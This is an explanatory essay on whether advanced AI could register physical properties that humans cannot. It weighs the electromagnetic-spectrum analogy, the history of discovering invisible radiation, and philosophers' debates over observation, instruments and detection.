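# Could advanced AI perceive physical phenomena beyond human senses? What the electromagnetic spectrum analogy shows

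## The question and the two arguments

Each human sense organ responds to only some of the physical events that reach it. The eye, for example, responds to visible light, a narrow band of the electromagnetic spectrum, which runs from radio waves to gamma rays. Some writers infer from such limits that an advanced artificial intelligence (AI), which does not depend on eyes and ears, might perceive physical properties of the world that people can never reach. This is the narrow-band argument. Other people reply that anything that affects an AI has to act on the ordinary matter in its hardware, so it could also act on a measuring instrument, which people can read. This is the causal-connection argument.

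Both arguments are about what any perceiver made of matter could detect, so neither depends on what a particular AI system can do. Much of the disagreement comes from the word "beyond", which covers several different situations.

### A camera and a remote control

A television remote control sends its commands as flashes of infrared light, which has a slightly longer wavelength than red light. NASA gives a remote's typical wavelength as around 940 nanometers (billionths of a meter). The person pressing the button can't see the flashes, but if they point the remote at a phone camera, a flashing spot often appears on the phone's screen. In the photograph that accompanies National Science Week's *See your TV remote signal* (2020), the spot is a purple glow.

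The eye and the camera receive the same light but respond to it differently. The back of the eye holds receptors, cells that respond to one kind of stimulus by starting a nerve signal. Their pigments change shape when they absorb visible light, but infrared light at 940 nanometers carries too little energy per particle to cause that change regularly. The camera's sensor, a device that changes measurably when a stimulus reaches it, is a silicon chip, and infrared light at this wavelength can knock electrons loose in silicon. A circuit measures the loose charge at each point on the chip and turns it into a number, and the phone uses these numbers to set the brightness of each point on its screen.

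Physicists use the word coupling for how strongly one physical thing affects another. The remote's light couples well enough to silicon but hardly at all to the eye's pigments. Coupling is always between two things, so a signal is weak or strong only relative to what it acts on.

Transduction is the conversion of one kind of physical signal into another, as when the chip turns light into charge. Sense organs do this too. In a talk recorded by Big Think, the neuroscientist David Eagleman describes hearing as the conversion of compression waves in air into electrical signals for the brain. The phone's last step is translation, which converts a signal outside the human sensory range into one inside it. The purple on the screen is ordinary visible light that the screen emits because the sensor registered infrared, not the color of infrared itself.

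An organism's sensory range is the set of stimuli to which its unaided receptors respond, and its limits are less sharply defined than the example suggests. People can feel infrared radiation as warmth on the skin under a heater bulb, as National Science Week points out, but a remote control emits far too little for them to feel.

Cameras have limits too, because what a machine detects depends on its sensor and on what its makers put in front of it. Manufacturers try to filter out infrared light, as The Naked Scientists explain, and the remote shows up on the screen only because some of it gets through. In a classroom demonstration from the Carolina Knowledge Center, students try both cameras on one device. The light appears with the front-facing camera but not with the rear-facing one, most likely because the rear camera has a better filter.

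The camera detects the infrared light, meaning that its state depends reliably on whether the light is there. A system perceives something when it also uses what it detects to discriminate, track or act, as a television does when it changes channel. Neither word implies a conscious sensation, which is called experience here.

### Uexküll's Umwelt

The biologist Jakob von Uexküll held that each species lives in its own Umwelt (German for "environment"), his term for the part of the world it can sense. He distinguished this from the Umgebung, the surroundings as an outside observer would describe them.

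His standard example is the tick. A tick has no eyes, but its light-sensitive skin guides it to the top of a blade of grass. It waits there until the smell of butyric acid, which mammals' skin glands give off, makes it let go and fall. If it lands on something at about 37 °C, it has found a mammal, and it feels its way through the hair to a bare patch of skin and feeds. A forest also contains birdsong, colors and weather, but almost all that matters to the tick is a smell, a temperature and the feel of hair.

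The philosopher Josef Pieper argued that people differ from ticks in more than the number of things they can sense. In his view, plants and animals live in an Umwelt, while reason lets a human being live in the Welt, the world as a whole.

The concept has since appeared in writing about AI. Albrecht, in *After automation*, describes AI models as "more like another animal, with different senses", and compares them to desert ants, which navigate by counting their steps. She wants machines to render the models' world in forms that people can take in, such as a tug on the wrist that points toward home, and does not conclude that this world is closed to people.

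### The narrow-band argument

Written out in full, the argument has four premises, the last of which is also its conclusion.

- **N1.** Human senses respond to a small part of what exists.
- **N2.** AI is not tied to human senses.
- **N3.** So AI could register properties that send humans no signal.
- **N4.** Those properties would stay inaccessible to humans.

N1 is older than the current interest in AI and has been used for other purposes. In *Can Technology Make Us Even More Human?*, Nosta (2018) writes that "We see just a very small part of the electromagnetic spectrum", then discusses enhancing people through hearing aids, implants and gene editing. Eagleman also starts from N1, saying that a news channel's broadcast passes through a person's body unnoticed because the body has no receptors for it. He then proposes building devices that pick up infrared and ultraviolet light and feed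 the data into the brain. Both men treat N1 as a reason to expect human perception to grow.

N2 and N3 both appear in *Reflections on "Can AI Understand Our Universe?"* (Wang, 2025). Wang, an astrophysicist, writes that AI can sense the world through neutrinos, particles that pass through most matter undisturbed, and through gravitational waves, which are ripples in space and time. He claims that an AI with neutrino data can "directly perceive" what happens inside a star, and he calls the resulting ability "super-intuition". He also writes that telescopes and microscopes have taken people past the limits of their senses, and the AI he describes gets its data from instruments.

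The best-known statement near N4 comes from Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher. In The Wall Street Journal's *The Challenge of Being Human in the Age of AI*, they credit AI with "uncovering previously imperceptible but potentially vital aspects of reality". They then ask what happens to human thought if "AI perceives aspects of reality humans cannot". That question is conditional, and their book *The Age of AI* also hedges. Gizmodo's *Thinking, As We Know It, May Cease to Exist* highlights the book's claim that AI will detect things that people have not detected. In extracts published by Principus, a business website, the claim continues with "or perhaps cannot detect". Elsewhere the book refers to things people "may never directly know", which leaves open whether people could know them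 indirectly. The extracts also acknowledge that an AI can process only the inputs its designers built it to recognize.

Malik (2024), in *Reality, Humanity & AI*, comes closest to making the whole chain of argument. He draws on the philosopher Immanuel Kant's idea that the reality people perceive depends on what their senses capture and how their brains interpret it. He writes that AI "may not be constrained by any of these parameters", or at least not in the same ways, and so "may see a more authentic reality". He adds that AI may present people with findings they cannot understand, because it cannot explain how it reached them.

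### The causal-connection argument

The reply starts from the hardware.

- **C1.** An AI registers a phenomenon only if the phenomenon changes the AI's physical state.
- **C2.** What changes one piece of ordinary matter can change another, such as an instrument.
- **C3.** Such a change can be amplified into something people observe.

If all three hold, then whatever an AI can register, people can observe too, at one remove.

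C1 rests on how computers represent information. An AI's inputs are numbers, and the machine stores each number as a physical state, such as an amount of charge in a memory cell. If some property of the world could vary without changing any state of the hardware, the AI's calculations would run identically whatever the property did, and its output could contain no information about that property. Greater intelligence would not change this. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, allow their imagined superintelligence any amount of memory and computing power, and still describe it as "bound by the physical laws of our universe".

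C2 is the further claim that an AI's hardware contains no special matter. Processors are made of silicon, copper and other materials that laboratories also use to build detectors. If a phenomenon can shift the charge in an AI's chip, it should be able to do the same in a similar chip that belongs to a physicist.

In C3, amplification means using an outside supply of energy to turn a small change into a larger, corresponding one. In a Geiger counter, for example, a single particle of radiation knocks electrons loose in a tube of gas. A high voltage drives those electrons into other atoms, freeing many more. The resulting pulse of current makes a loudspeaker click, which people can hear even though they can't hear the particle itself.

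An exchange on an internet philosophy forum contains a rough version of this reply and of one answer to it. Manuel (2021), in *Complete vs. Incomplete Reality*, suggested that there might be important phenomena that shape how people view the world but that people "utterly fail to detect". Another member, PoeticUniverse, responded that instruments already detect what the senses miss, "although not yet dark matter". Manuel agreed about instruments but thought the point did not go far enough. He argued that people can only build machines that magnify what they already have some access to, such as electromagnetic radiation, so a phenomenon to which they have no access at all would never prompt anyone to build the right machine.

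The two arguments are more compatible than their conclusions suggest. Someone who accepts C1 to C3 can also accept N1 and N2. They can accept N3 if "no signal" means no signal to the unaided senses, as in the case of the person holding the remote, but not if it means no signal to any instrument. They must reject N4 if "inaccessible" means that people could never observe the property by any means.

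### Four ways of being beyond humans

The examples in this literature show different kinds of human limits. Neutrinos are physical, but human receptors don't register them. Kissinger and his co-authors, and Malik after them, also rely on AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that taught itself chess and found strategies human players had missed. Those players could see every piece on the board, so their senses weren't the limit. At least four different conditions can put something beyond human beings.

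A phenomenon may lie outside the range of human senses. For example, the infrared flash of a remote control reaches a person's eyes, but their eyes do not respond to it. A suitable sensor and a screen are enough to make the flash visible.

A phenomenon may have no usable causal link to the observer. Suppose a star a thousand light-years away exploded last year. Nothing travels faster than light, so no trace of the explosion can have reached Earth, and no eye, telescope or computer here can register it yet. The explosion is outside the observer's light cone, the region of space and time that signals travelling no faster than light could connect to the observer. *What could a superintelligent AI do, and what would be physically impossible* treats this as a limit for a superintelligence too, unless present physics turns out to be wrong. A link is also unusable if it exists but is too faint for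 any practical detector.

Data that people already hold may contain information that no one has extracted. *The Age of AI* describes how researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology searched a library of 61,000 molecules for a new antibiotic. They trained a model to predict which molecules would kill bacteria, then used it to look for one that was also nontoxic and unlike any existing antibiotic. Only one molecule met these conditions, and they named it halicin. Its structure was already on file, but nobody had used it to work out what the molecule would do to bacteria. Usable information is the part of the information in data that an observer with limited computing power can extract, so two observers with the same data can extract very different amounts.

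Finally, a phenomenon may be inconceivable to humans. A dog can hear every word of a lecture on tax law but cannot understand it, because the dog cannot form the concept of a tax. Philosophers call it cognitive closure when a mind cannot grasp certain truths, whatever data it receives, because it cannot form the necessary concepts. Manuel imagines an intelligent alien for whom quantum indeterminacy, the element of chance in the behavior of very small things, is as obvious as the Sun's apparent motion across the sky is to people. Philosophers dispute whether any truths are beyond human understanding because humans cannot form the concepts.

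## What the spectrum analogy shows and does not show

Writers who argue from N1, the premise that human senses respond to a small part of what exists, often support it with the share of the electromagnetic spectrum that people can see. *Visible Light* (2025), from the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), puts this share at about 0.0035%, while Eagleman, in Edge's *The Umwelt*, puts it at less than a ten-trillionth. The two figures differ by a factor of at least 350 million, and neither source includes a method. Both figures can be right, because the share depends on how one measures distance along the spectrum.

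### How much of the spectrum people see

The frequency of an electromagnetic wave is the number of crests that pass each second, measured in hertz (Hz), and its wavelength is the distance from one crest to the next. Frequency times wavelength equals the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometers per second, so a higher frequency means a shorter wavelength. The human eye responds to wavelengths from about 380 to 750 nanometers, or frequencies from about 790 down to 400 terahertz (trillions of hertz). Suppose the whole spectrum runs from 3 Hz, where a single wave is 100,000 kilometers long, to 3×10²⁰ Hz, where a gamma ray has a wavelength of a trillionth of a meter.

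Measured in factors of ten, the visible band makes up about 1.5% of the spectrum. The highest frequency is 10²⁰ times the lowest, so the spectrum spans 20 factors of ten. The visible band spans 0.295 factors of ten, because 750 divided by 380 is 1.97, and the base-10 logarithm of 1.97 is 0.295.

On a linear frequency scale, the visible band is 3.9×10¹⁴ Hz wide and the spectrum is 3×10²⁰ Hz wide, so the band makes up about 0.0001% of the spectrum. On a linear wavelength scale, the band is 370 nanometers wide and the spectrum is 100,000 kilometers wide, so the share drops to about 4×10⁻¹⁵, or four parts in a quadrillion.

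Nothing in physics makes any one of these scales the right one. On the linear frequency scale, the upper half of the spectrum is all gamma rays, while on the linear wavelength scale, half of the spectrum lies between 3 and 6 Hz.

The endpoints are also a choice, since the theory of electromagnetism sets no lowest or highest frequency. *The Spectrum of the Universe* (Hill, Masui and Scott, 2018) compiles measurements of the radiation that reaches Earth from beyond the Milky Way, which astronomers can observe from about 10⁸ to 10²⁵ Hz. Using that range instead changes the linear shares enormously but the logarithmic share very little.

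| Way of counting | Visible share, 3 Hz to 3×10²⁰ Hz | Visible share, 10⁸ to 10²⁵ Hz |
|---|---|---|
| Factors of ten | 1.5×10⁻² | 1.7×10⁻² |
| Linear in frequency | 1.3×10⁻⁶ | 3.9×10⁻¹¹ |
| Linear in wavelength | 3.7×10⁻¹⁵ | 1.2×10⁻⁷ |

NNSA's 0.0035% would follow from measuring the spectrum linearly in frequency, up to about 10¹⁹ Hz, roughly where X-rays give way to gamma rays. Eagleman's figure for Edge fits a linear measurement in wavelength that includes waves thousands of kilometers long.

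One could also measure visible light's share of the energy, which doesn't depend on the scale of the axis but does depend on where the observer is. Visible light makes up around 40% of the energy in sunlight, but no more than about 2% of the energy in radiation from beyond the Milky Way, averaged over that radiation. Hill and colleagues put the energy of the microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the hot early universe, at about 4.2×10⁻¹⁴ joules per cubic meter. The peak that contains starlight holds only about 10⁻¹⁵ joules per cubic meter, and much of that peak is infrared.

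None of these figures measures how much of reality people miss. A wide range of wavelengths can carry very little information. Wavelengths above one kilometer make up about 99.999% of the spectrum when it is measured linearly by wavelength, but they correspond to frequencies below 300,000 Hz, which is roughly enough bandwidth for one FM radio station. Different bands also repeat much of the same information, as when an infrared photograph and an ordinary one show the same tree. And much of the world, from sound to the chemistry of smell, isn't electromagnetic radiation, so the spectrum doesn't include it.

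The percentages can understate what people miss, because people don't see every difference within the visible band. Color vision depends on three kinds of receptor cell, so a mixture of red and green light can look the same as pure yellow light. In 1868 astronomers used a prism to spread out the Sun's light and found a yellow line that matched no known element. It turned out to come from helium. The line is well inside the visible band, but the unaided eye can't separate it from the yellows on either side.

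### Why eyes use this band

An animal on Earth has good physical reasons to use the visible band, even though the narrow-band argument can make that band seem arbitrary. The first is the supply of light. According to *Vision as an Energy-Driven Process* (2020), wavelengths between about 400 and 700 nanometers carry some 40% of the energy that arrives from the Sun. Berkeley Lab's *Light and infrared radiation* gives a similar figure of 39%, with 54% in the infrared and 7% in the ultraviolet.

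Michigan State University's *Visible spectrum* suggests that people see in this band because sunlight peaks there. That explanation is less secure, because the position of the peak depends on whether output is measured by wavelength or by frequency. For a body as hot as the Sun's surface, output per nanometer peaks near 500 nanometers, in the green, but output per hertz peaks near 880 nanometers, in the infrared. The 40% share is the same with either measure.

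The light also has to get through air and water. Ozone absorbs almost all the ultraviolet below 315 nanometers, while most visible light passes through the atmosphere. *Spectral signatures of photosynthesis I*, a review of how living things on Earth absorb light, compares sunlight before and after it crosses 5 centimeters of pure water. Most of the visible light gets through, but the water strongly absorbs the near infrared. At 1,000 nanometers, about 2 centimeters of water absorbs half the light, and the human eyeball is about that deep and filled mostly with water.

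*Compendium solar spectrum formation* (2021) attributes this to evolution, with human eyesight still reflecting an aquatic past when the useful light was whatever could penetrate the sea. That's plausible, but other animals show that physics doesn't fix the exact range an animal can sense. Bees see ultraviolet but little beyond 590 nanometers, and some snakes have heat-sensitive organs that respond to wavelengths from 5,000 to 30,000 nanometers.

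The energy of each particle of light, or photon, also matters. It is proportional to the light's frequency. Visible photons carry about 1.65 to 3.26 electronvolts (eV, a unit of energy used for single particles), which is enough to change the shape of a pigment molecule. An FM radio photon carries about 0.0000004 eV. The random jostling of molecules at body temperature involves about 0.03 eV, so heat alone would constantly set off any pigment sensitive enough to respond to a single radio photon. Breaking a typical bond between two carbon atoms takes about 3.6 eV, and ultraviolet photons with more energy than that can damage the molecules that absorb them, including DNA. *Vision as an Energy-Driven Process* notes that some of the earliest light-sensitive compounds helped cells avoid ultraviolet light and repair the damage it caused.

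Long waves have another drawback, which is that they blur. Thomas (2018), in *What can we see?*, gives the formula for the smallest angle θ that a round opening of width d can resolve with light of wavelength λ:

θ ≈ 1.22 λ/d

The human eye resolves angles of about 0.0003 radians, or a sixtieth of a degree. For green light, the formula gives an opening of about 2 millimeters, the size of a pupil in daylight. For FM radio waves, which are about 3 meters long, an equally sharp eye would need an opening about 12 kilometers across. In *What if I could see in radio instead of light?* on a physics forum, DaveC426913 imagined that radio-sensitive eyes would see his living room walls as almost transparent and a block of metal as a fuzzy blob.

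The range of human vision has no sharp limits. The eye's lens absorbs most ultraviolet between 315 and 400 nanometers before it reaches the retina, and people who have lost a lens can see some of it. According to a course page from the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, people with young eyes and very bright sources can see from about 310 to 1,050 nanometers. The ultraviolet looks bluish white to them and the infrared looks deep red, and they don't report new colors.

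### How people found the invisible parts

Until 1800 nobody knew that light continued past the colors of the rainbow. The astronomer William Herschel was using a prism and thermometers to measure how much each color of sunlight heated things. When he placed a thermometer just past the red end of the spectrum, where there was nothing to see, it rose higher than it had in any of the colors. The visible effect was the level of the liquid in a glass tube. (The size of the rise owed something to his prism, which squeezes infrared into a narrower strip than visible light.)

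A year later Johann Ritter tested the violet end of the spectrum with silver chloride, a white salt that darkens in light. It darkened fastest just beyond the violet. Neither man knew how his discovery was related to light. They named the rays for their effects. Herschel wrote of "calorific rays" and Ritter of chemical rays.

The discovery of radio waves began with a theory. In the 1860s James Clerk Maxwell worked out equations for electric and magnetic fields, and found that they allowed waves travelling at about the known speed of light. He concluded that light was a wave of this kind and that others must exist at other frequencies. Heinrich Hertz set out to test this in 1886. When he made a large spark jump across a gap in one circuit, small sparks appeared across a tiny gap in an unconnected loop of wire on the other side of the room.

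In 1895 Wilhelm Röntgen was studying electrical discharges in a glass tube wrapped in black cardboard to block its light. A fluorescent screen across the darkened room began to glow. He called the cause X-radiation because he didn't know what it was. Five years later Paul Villard was studying the radiation from radium with photographic plates. A magnet bent some of the rays, but others, now called gamma rays, went straight on and darkened a plate even behind a thin sheet of lead. Physicists didn't measure the wavelengths of gamma rays until 1914, when they confirmed that these were the same sort of radiation as X-rays.

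Sometimes the equipment prevented detection. Air, quartz lenses and the gelatin on ordinary photographic plates all absorb the shortest ultraviolet, so a standard laboratory setup could not record it. In 1893, Victor Schumann pumped out the air, used a fluorite prism and lenses instead of quartz ones, and made plates with very little gelatin. Ultraviolet below about 195 nanometers then left a visible mark on the plates.

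### Unseen values and unknown kinds

Maxwell's equations describe radio waves, green light and gamma rays as waves of different frequencies in the same electromagnetic field. Each invisible band is therefore a range of frequencies, a quantity physicists already understand. A physicist can use the equations to describe a wave at a frequency no one has observed, including how fast it would travel and what sort of antenna would pick it up.

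The cosmic microwave background illustrates how radiation can become invisible to humans without becoming a different kind of thing. Hill and colleagues explain that this radiation last scattered off matter about 400,000 years after the Big Bang, when the universe was at about 3,000 kelvin. That is about as hot as the filament of an old-fashioned light bulb, so a human eye could have seen some of the radiation. The expansion of the universe has since stretched its wavelengths about 1,100 times, turning it into microwaves, which humans cannot see.

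Extending a known scale does not reveal a new kind of quantity. Someone who knows only length, weight and temperature could extend all three scales forever without finding electric charge. To find charge, people had to notice new effects, such as rubbed amber attracting straw, and form a new concept to explain them. Similarly, gravitational waves, neutrinos and dark matter are not on the electromagnetic spectrum, however far one extends it.

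The spectrum directly illustrates only unseen values of a known quantity, frequency, which weakens its support for N3, the claim that AI could register properties that send humans no signal. If a "property" means another frequency of light, N3 is true but unremarkable, since a phone camera can already show the infrared flash of a remote control. If it means an unknown kind of quantity, the narrowness of the visible band isn't evidence that any such quantity exists. The visible band could be much narrower or wider without changing how many other kinds of quantity there are.

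A better reading of the analogy, though, doesn't use percentages. In 1799 an educated person might well have said that people could see all of the Sun's radiation. Nobody could have worked out the true share, because that requires knowing about the rest. In his essay for Edge, Eagleman argues that each organism presumably takes its own Umwelt for the whole of reality. He compares human beings to a person born blind, who doesn't experience a dark hole where sight should be. On this reading, nobody can tell from a list of known forces and particles alone whether it is complete, and people today may be as ignorant of something important as everyone was of infrared in 1799.

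The spectrum analogy also blurs the line between new values on a known scale and new kinds of thing. Infrared, X-rays and gamma rays all looked like new kinds of thing to the people who found them, and physicists only later placed them on a single scale. Nobody in 1800 could have used the distinction to say what remained to be found. This is a good reason to expect surprises from physics, but it applies to people and machines alike and doesn't give machines an advantage.

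### What the history says about N4

According to N4, the properties an AI registers would stay inaccessible to humans. The history of the spectrum is an awkward example to support this, because between 1800 and 1900 people discovered infrared, ultraviolet, radio waves, X-rays and gamma rays without any increase in their sensory range. They made each discovery by noticing something visible.

The same episodes bear on Manuel's objection that people only build machines to magnify what they already have some access to. Herschel was using thermometers to measure the heat of the visible colors, and Röntgen was studying electrical discharges. Neither man was looking for a new kind of radiation, but infrared heated the liquid in Herschel's thermometer and X-rays made the chemical on Röntgen's screen glow. People can therefore discover a phenomenon through its effect on equipment built for another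 purpose, and then build machines to detect it.

Some gaps remain in measurements of the spectrum, but they have little to do with human senses. Hill and colleagues report that the ultraviolet background is the least well measured, mainly because hydrogen gas between the stars absorbs much of it. At the low-frequency end, the thin ionized gas in the Milky Way blocks radio waves below about 1 million hertz, even for instruments in space. An AI with its own antenna in the same place would miss the same signals.

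A teenager asked physicists at the University of Illinois (2007) a question very close to N4, whether people might lack senses they would need to understand the universe, even with scientific instruments. One physicist answered that anything with "any impact at all on something else" can be detected with some apparatus. His colleague added that anything that interacts with ordinary matter, directly or indirectly, "should someday be detectable". The discoveries of the nineteenth century fit that answer but can't prove it, because they all involve radiation that acts fairly readily on common materials, and a list of discoveries can't include whatever nobody has discovered. A defender of N4 can point to that gap, but the record contains no example of what N4 needs, a phenomenon that acts on one piece of laboratory equipment and can't be made to register on another.

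## Detecting, observing and experiencing

The common pipistrelle, a small European bat, hunts with calls at about 45,000 hertz. People can't hear much above 20,000 hertz, so an AI connected to an ultrasonic microphone could respond to a call while a person beside the microphone heard nothing. Whether the AI perceives the call depends on what "perceive" means.

If perceiving means responding without equipment, people can't perceive a bat's call, but neither can the AI, which has no access to sound without a microphone. If equipment is allowed, both can, because naturalists carry bat detectors, handheld devices that lower the call to a pitch people can hear. If perceiving means having a conscious sensation, nobody knows whether the AI perceives anything. The claim that the AI perceives the call and people can't is clearly true only if the AI can use its microphone but the person can't use a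 bat detector. N4, the premise that what an AI registers would stay inaccessible to humans, gets some of its appeal from this uneven comparison.

### Four systems compared

Detecting something requires only a reliable response to it, perceiving it also requires using that response in some way, and experiencing it requires a conscious sensation. In familiar cases, the three do not all occur together.

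| System | What it detects | Does it perceive? | Does it experience? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Room temperature | Yes, in a minimal way | Almost nobody thinks so |
| Bat | Echoes of its calls | Yes | Probably |
| Infrared camera | Infrared radiation | Not by itself | Almost nobody thinks so |
| AI reading a sensor | Whatever the sensor passes on | Only if it uses the reading | Open |

In an old-fashioned thermostat, a metal strip bends as the room cools and closes a switch that turns on the heating. The thermostat acts on the temperature, so it counts as perceiving it, although it distinguishes only "too cold" from "warm enough". This is a low standard, but it suits a dispute about access to physical properties, since a thermostat certainly has access to temperature. A bat does far more with echoes. It uses their delay, about a hundredth of a second for an insect 1.7 meters away,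 to judge distance and catch the insect. An infrared camera that only stores pictures detects infrared without perceiving it, until a person or a program uses the pictures.

The AI is the hardest of the four to classify, because it can give a good answer without using its sensor. Given a thermal image of a kitchen, a model might say the stove is hot because it read the image, or because that is a likely thing to say about stoves. Sminchisescu (2026), in *Generalist Open-World Temporal Perception*, warns against confusing verbal description with perception, and notes that a fluent answer may reflect patterns in the training data instead of the scene. A simple check is to show the model a thermal image of the same kitchen with the stove cold. If the answer doesn't change, the model wasn't perceiving the heat, however good the sensor was.

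### Maxwell's continuum and van Fraassen's line

Philosophers of science usually ask what people can "observe", meaning what they can perceive well enough for it to count as direct evidence. They argued about whether instruments let people observe things long before anyone asked the question about AI.

In *The Ontological Status of Theoretical Entities* (1962), the philosopher Grover Maxwell argued that no natural line separates observing from inferring. He described a continuous series that runs from looking through a vacuum to looking through a windowpane, glasses, binoculars, a weak microscope and a powerful one. Anyone who says that microscope users only infer what is on the slide has to say where in the series inferring begins. If it begins with the windowpane, a person looking through a closed window can only infer that it is raining.

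Maxwell also imagined a scientist named Jones, who lived before microscopes and attributed infection to living things too small to see, which he called "crobes". Philosophers declared the crobes unobservable in principle, because Jones's own theory put them below the limit of sight. The microscope later made them visible. Maxwell concluded that what is observable depends on science and can change as science does. He added that, without any change in physics, a human mutant might be born who could observe ultraviolet light or X-rays as other people observe visible light.

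An AI with a built-in X-ray sensor is much like the mutant Maxwell imagined, who could see X-rays. A radiographer with a photographic plate is further along his series from direct to instrument-aided observation. On Maxwell's view, then, the AI's access to X-rays is more convenient than the radiographer's but no different in kind.

Bas van Fraassen drew the line between observable and unobservable things that Maxwell thought arbitrary. In *The Scientific Image* (1980) he defended constructive empiricism, the view that science aims only at theories that are right about what people can observe. A scientist can accept a theory without believing its claims about anything else. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism*, only unaided perception counts as observation on this view. The moons of Jupiter are observable because anyone who went there would see them,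 but a person using a microscope sees an image, not a cell. Van Fraassen agreed that "observable" is vague, but thought a vague word is still useful if it has clear cases on both sides.

The possibility of mutants didn't change van Fraassen's view either. Wentz (1993), in *Constructive Empiricism*, quotes him asking in reply whether a heavy copper mortar is breakable because a giant could break it. For van Fraassen, the "able" in "observable" refers to what human bodies can do, as it does in "breakable" and "portable".

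The narrow-band argument seems to depend on this view, which implies that people will never observe infrared radiation, however many cameras they build. But the view also implies that they don't observe green light. Van Fraassen (2001), in *Constructive Empiricism Now*, describes a tabletop demonstration by the physicist Arthur Zajonc, in which a lamp and lenses send light into a box without lighting up anything inside it. A person looking through a viewport sees only blackness until a lever moves an object into the light, and then the object shines brightly. Van Fraassen concludes that people see lit objects and never the light itself. If he is right, people don't observe any part of the spectrum, including the visible band.

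He also accepts that instruments detect things, and denies only that this counts as observing them. People who share his view can still measure infrared, predict how it will behave and build remote controls that use it. "Inaccessible", the word used in N4, is a much stronger term than "unobservable" in his sense.

### Electron-microscope eyes

In 1985, Paul Churchland challenged van Fraassen's distinction between observing and detecting by imagining humanoids born with an electron microscope over the left eye as part of their bodies. The microscope projects an image onto a humanlike retina, and the rest of their nervous system is like ours. They would say they see viruses. A human who puts her left eye to the viewfinder of an electron microscope is in the same functional state, so Churchland thought it made no sense to say that they observe viruses and she doesn't.

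Churchland's argument also applies to an AI with a built-in camera. If having a sensor built in makes no difference to what its user can observe, then a person looking at the camera's output can observe what the AI can, at least to the extent that the output preserves it.

Van Fraassen replied that observability is relative to an epistemic community, the group of observers whose science is in question. If people accept the humanoids into their community, viruses become observable, because some of its members can see them. Otherwise, people will describe each humanoid as a human-like creature with a microscope attached and treat its reports as the readings of a reliable instrument.

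His reply makes it hard to defend N4 using his strict sense of "observe", because it leaves no case in which AI observes something that "we" cannot. If people accept an infrared-sensing AI into their community, then infrared is observable to that community, even though no human member can see it unaided. If they don't, the AI is an instrument, and its output is another reading for people to interpret.

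In 1980 van Fraassen said that people might enlarge the community through "ideological or moral decisions" to count other beings as persons. Wentz thinks they might also do so for practical reasons, and might admit creatures very unlike themselves. She expects the ability to communicate to matter a lot. By that standard current AI systems are plausible candidates, though many people who rely on an AI's readings would refuse to call it a person.

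Ian Hacking argued that we can trust what microscopes show. He described a machine that makes grids of the same shape in smaller and smaller sizes, until they are too small to see. Under a microscope the tiny grids have the expected shape, and microscopes that work by different physical processes show the same thing. Hacking thought it unreasonable to call this a coincidence. Van Fraassen answered that Hacking was assuming what he needed to prove, that the machine had made the invisible grids. He also denied that agreement between instruments must have a true explanation.

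In van Fraassen's own account, instruments create new things for people to see rather than serving as windows onto a hidden world. He compares their images to rainbows, which are public and can be recorded by cameras, even though no colored arch stands at any one place in the sky. People can check a tree's reflection in a pond by looking at the tree, but nobody can see a paramecium, a single-celled pond creature, with the naked eye to check the microscope's image. So he thinks a person may reasonably decline to believe that the image shows a real thing.

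Most scientists would find that degree of caution hard to maintain in a hospital laboratory. Even if people can reasonably be agnostic about what produces a sensor's readings, that gives an AI no advantage. The AI also has only the numbers from its sensor and can't compare them with the thing itself, so the same agnosticism would be reasonable for it.

### Observing the center of the Sun

Shapere's view, in *The Concept of Observation in Science and Philosophy* (1982), is much further from van Fraassen's than Maxwell's is. He started from how physicists describe an experiment on neutrinos from the Sun. The apparatus was a tank of chlorine-rich cleaning fluid deep in a mine, where a neutrino would occasionally turn a chlorine atom into a radioactive argon atom. Physicists said they were using it to observe the center of the Sun, and Shapere thought they were right. On his account, people directly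 observe a thing when information travels from it without interference to a suitable receptor, which doesn't have to be a sense organ.

By this test, sunlight does not let people observe the Sun's core directly. In The Penn Gazette's *The Particle Sleuths*, the physicist Paul Langacker says that a photon produced at the Sun's center takes about 10,000 years to reach the surface, and bounces around so much that it no longer reveals much about the reactions that made it. Neutrinos come straight out and reach Earth in a little over eight minutes. So by Shapere's standard, people can observe the Sun's core directly with a neutrino detector in a mine but not with their eyes.

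Scientists clearly use the word "observe" this way, and *Observation and Growth in Scientific Knowledge* (1986) describes such perceptual language as standard in scientific circles. Shapere's definition is more open to objection. According to *Shapere on Observation*, his examples are matters of probability, while his definition is all or nothing. The obvious repair is to make directness depend on how much the information changes on the way, but even then the definition doesn't give a sufficient condition for observing something.

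Shapere's account fits the astrophysicist Wang's claim that an AI with neutrino data can "directly perceive" the inside of a star. But if Shapere is right, physicists were already observing the inside of a star in 1982, and an AI connected to the same detector would have the same access they had.

### Newcomers who see more

In *Expanding the Empirical Realm*, Dellsén distinguishes two ways a community can come to observe more. It can admit new members with better senses (epistemic immigration), or its existing members can improve their own powers of observation (epistemic upgrading). One of his examples is a group of beings who perceive electromagnetic fields much as people see light. Adding a sensor for these fields could count as immigration if the sensor were part of an AI that people had accepted as a colleague, and as upgrading if a person wore it.

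He borrows a second distinction from Paul Humphreys. Some instruments extend the range of a property that people can already observe, as a microscope does with size, while others detect a property that people can't observe at all, such as a magnetic field. Empiricists are more reluctant to say that people observe through the second kind, where it seems natural to say that scientists only see numbers on a screen. Detecting the infrared flash of a remote control is a case of the first kind, since infrared is just another frequency of light.

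Van Fraassen's answer to Dellsén, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes, addresses a case very close to the dispute over N4. Suppose a community admits newcomers who report things that the original members can't observe. If the original members can reproduce these reports with instruments, they could have found out the same things without the newcomers, even if the reports overturn an accepted theory. But if they can't reproduce a report and it conflicts with an accepted theory, van Fraassen says, they can reasonably refuse to count it as an observation.

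N4 requires reports that nobody can reproduce. To everyone else, an AI that made them would look just like an AI with a broken sensor. C2, the premise that what changes one piece of ordinary matter can change another, implies that people could eventually tell the difference if a real phenomenon were acting on the AI's hardware. If C2 is false, they might never be able to.

### The sensors an AI has

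An AI model has no native sensory range, unlike a pipistrelle bat, which grows ears that respond to ultrasound. The numbers the model works on can come from a camera, a microphone, a seismometer or a typed file, so its range depends on which sensors someone has attached to it.

An AI's hardware responds to some physical effects directly. Processors heat up, and particles from space occasionally flip a value stored in a memory chip. Engineers treat these effects as faults and design systems to correct them, so they normally leave no trace in the AI's calculations.

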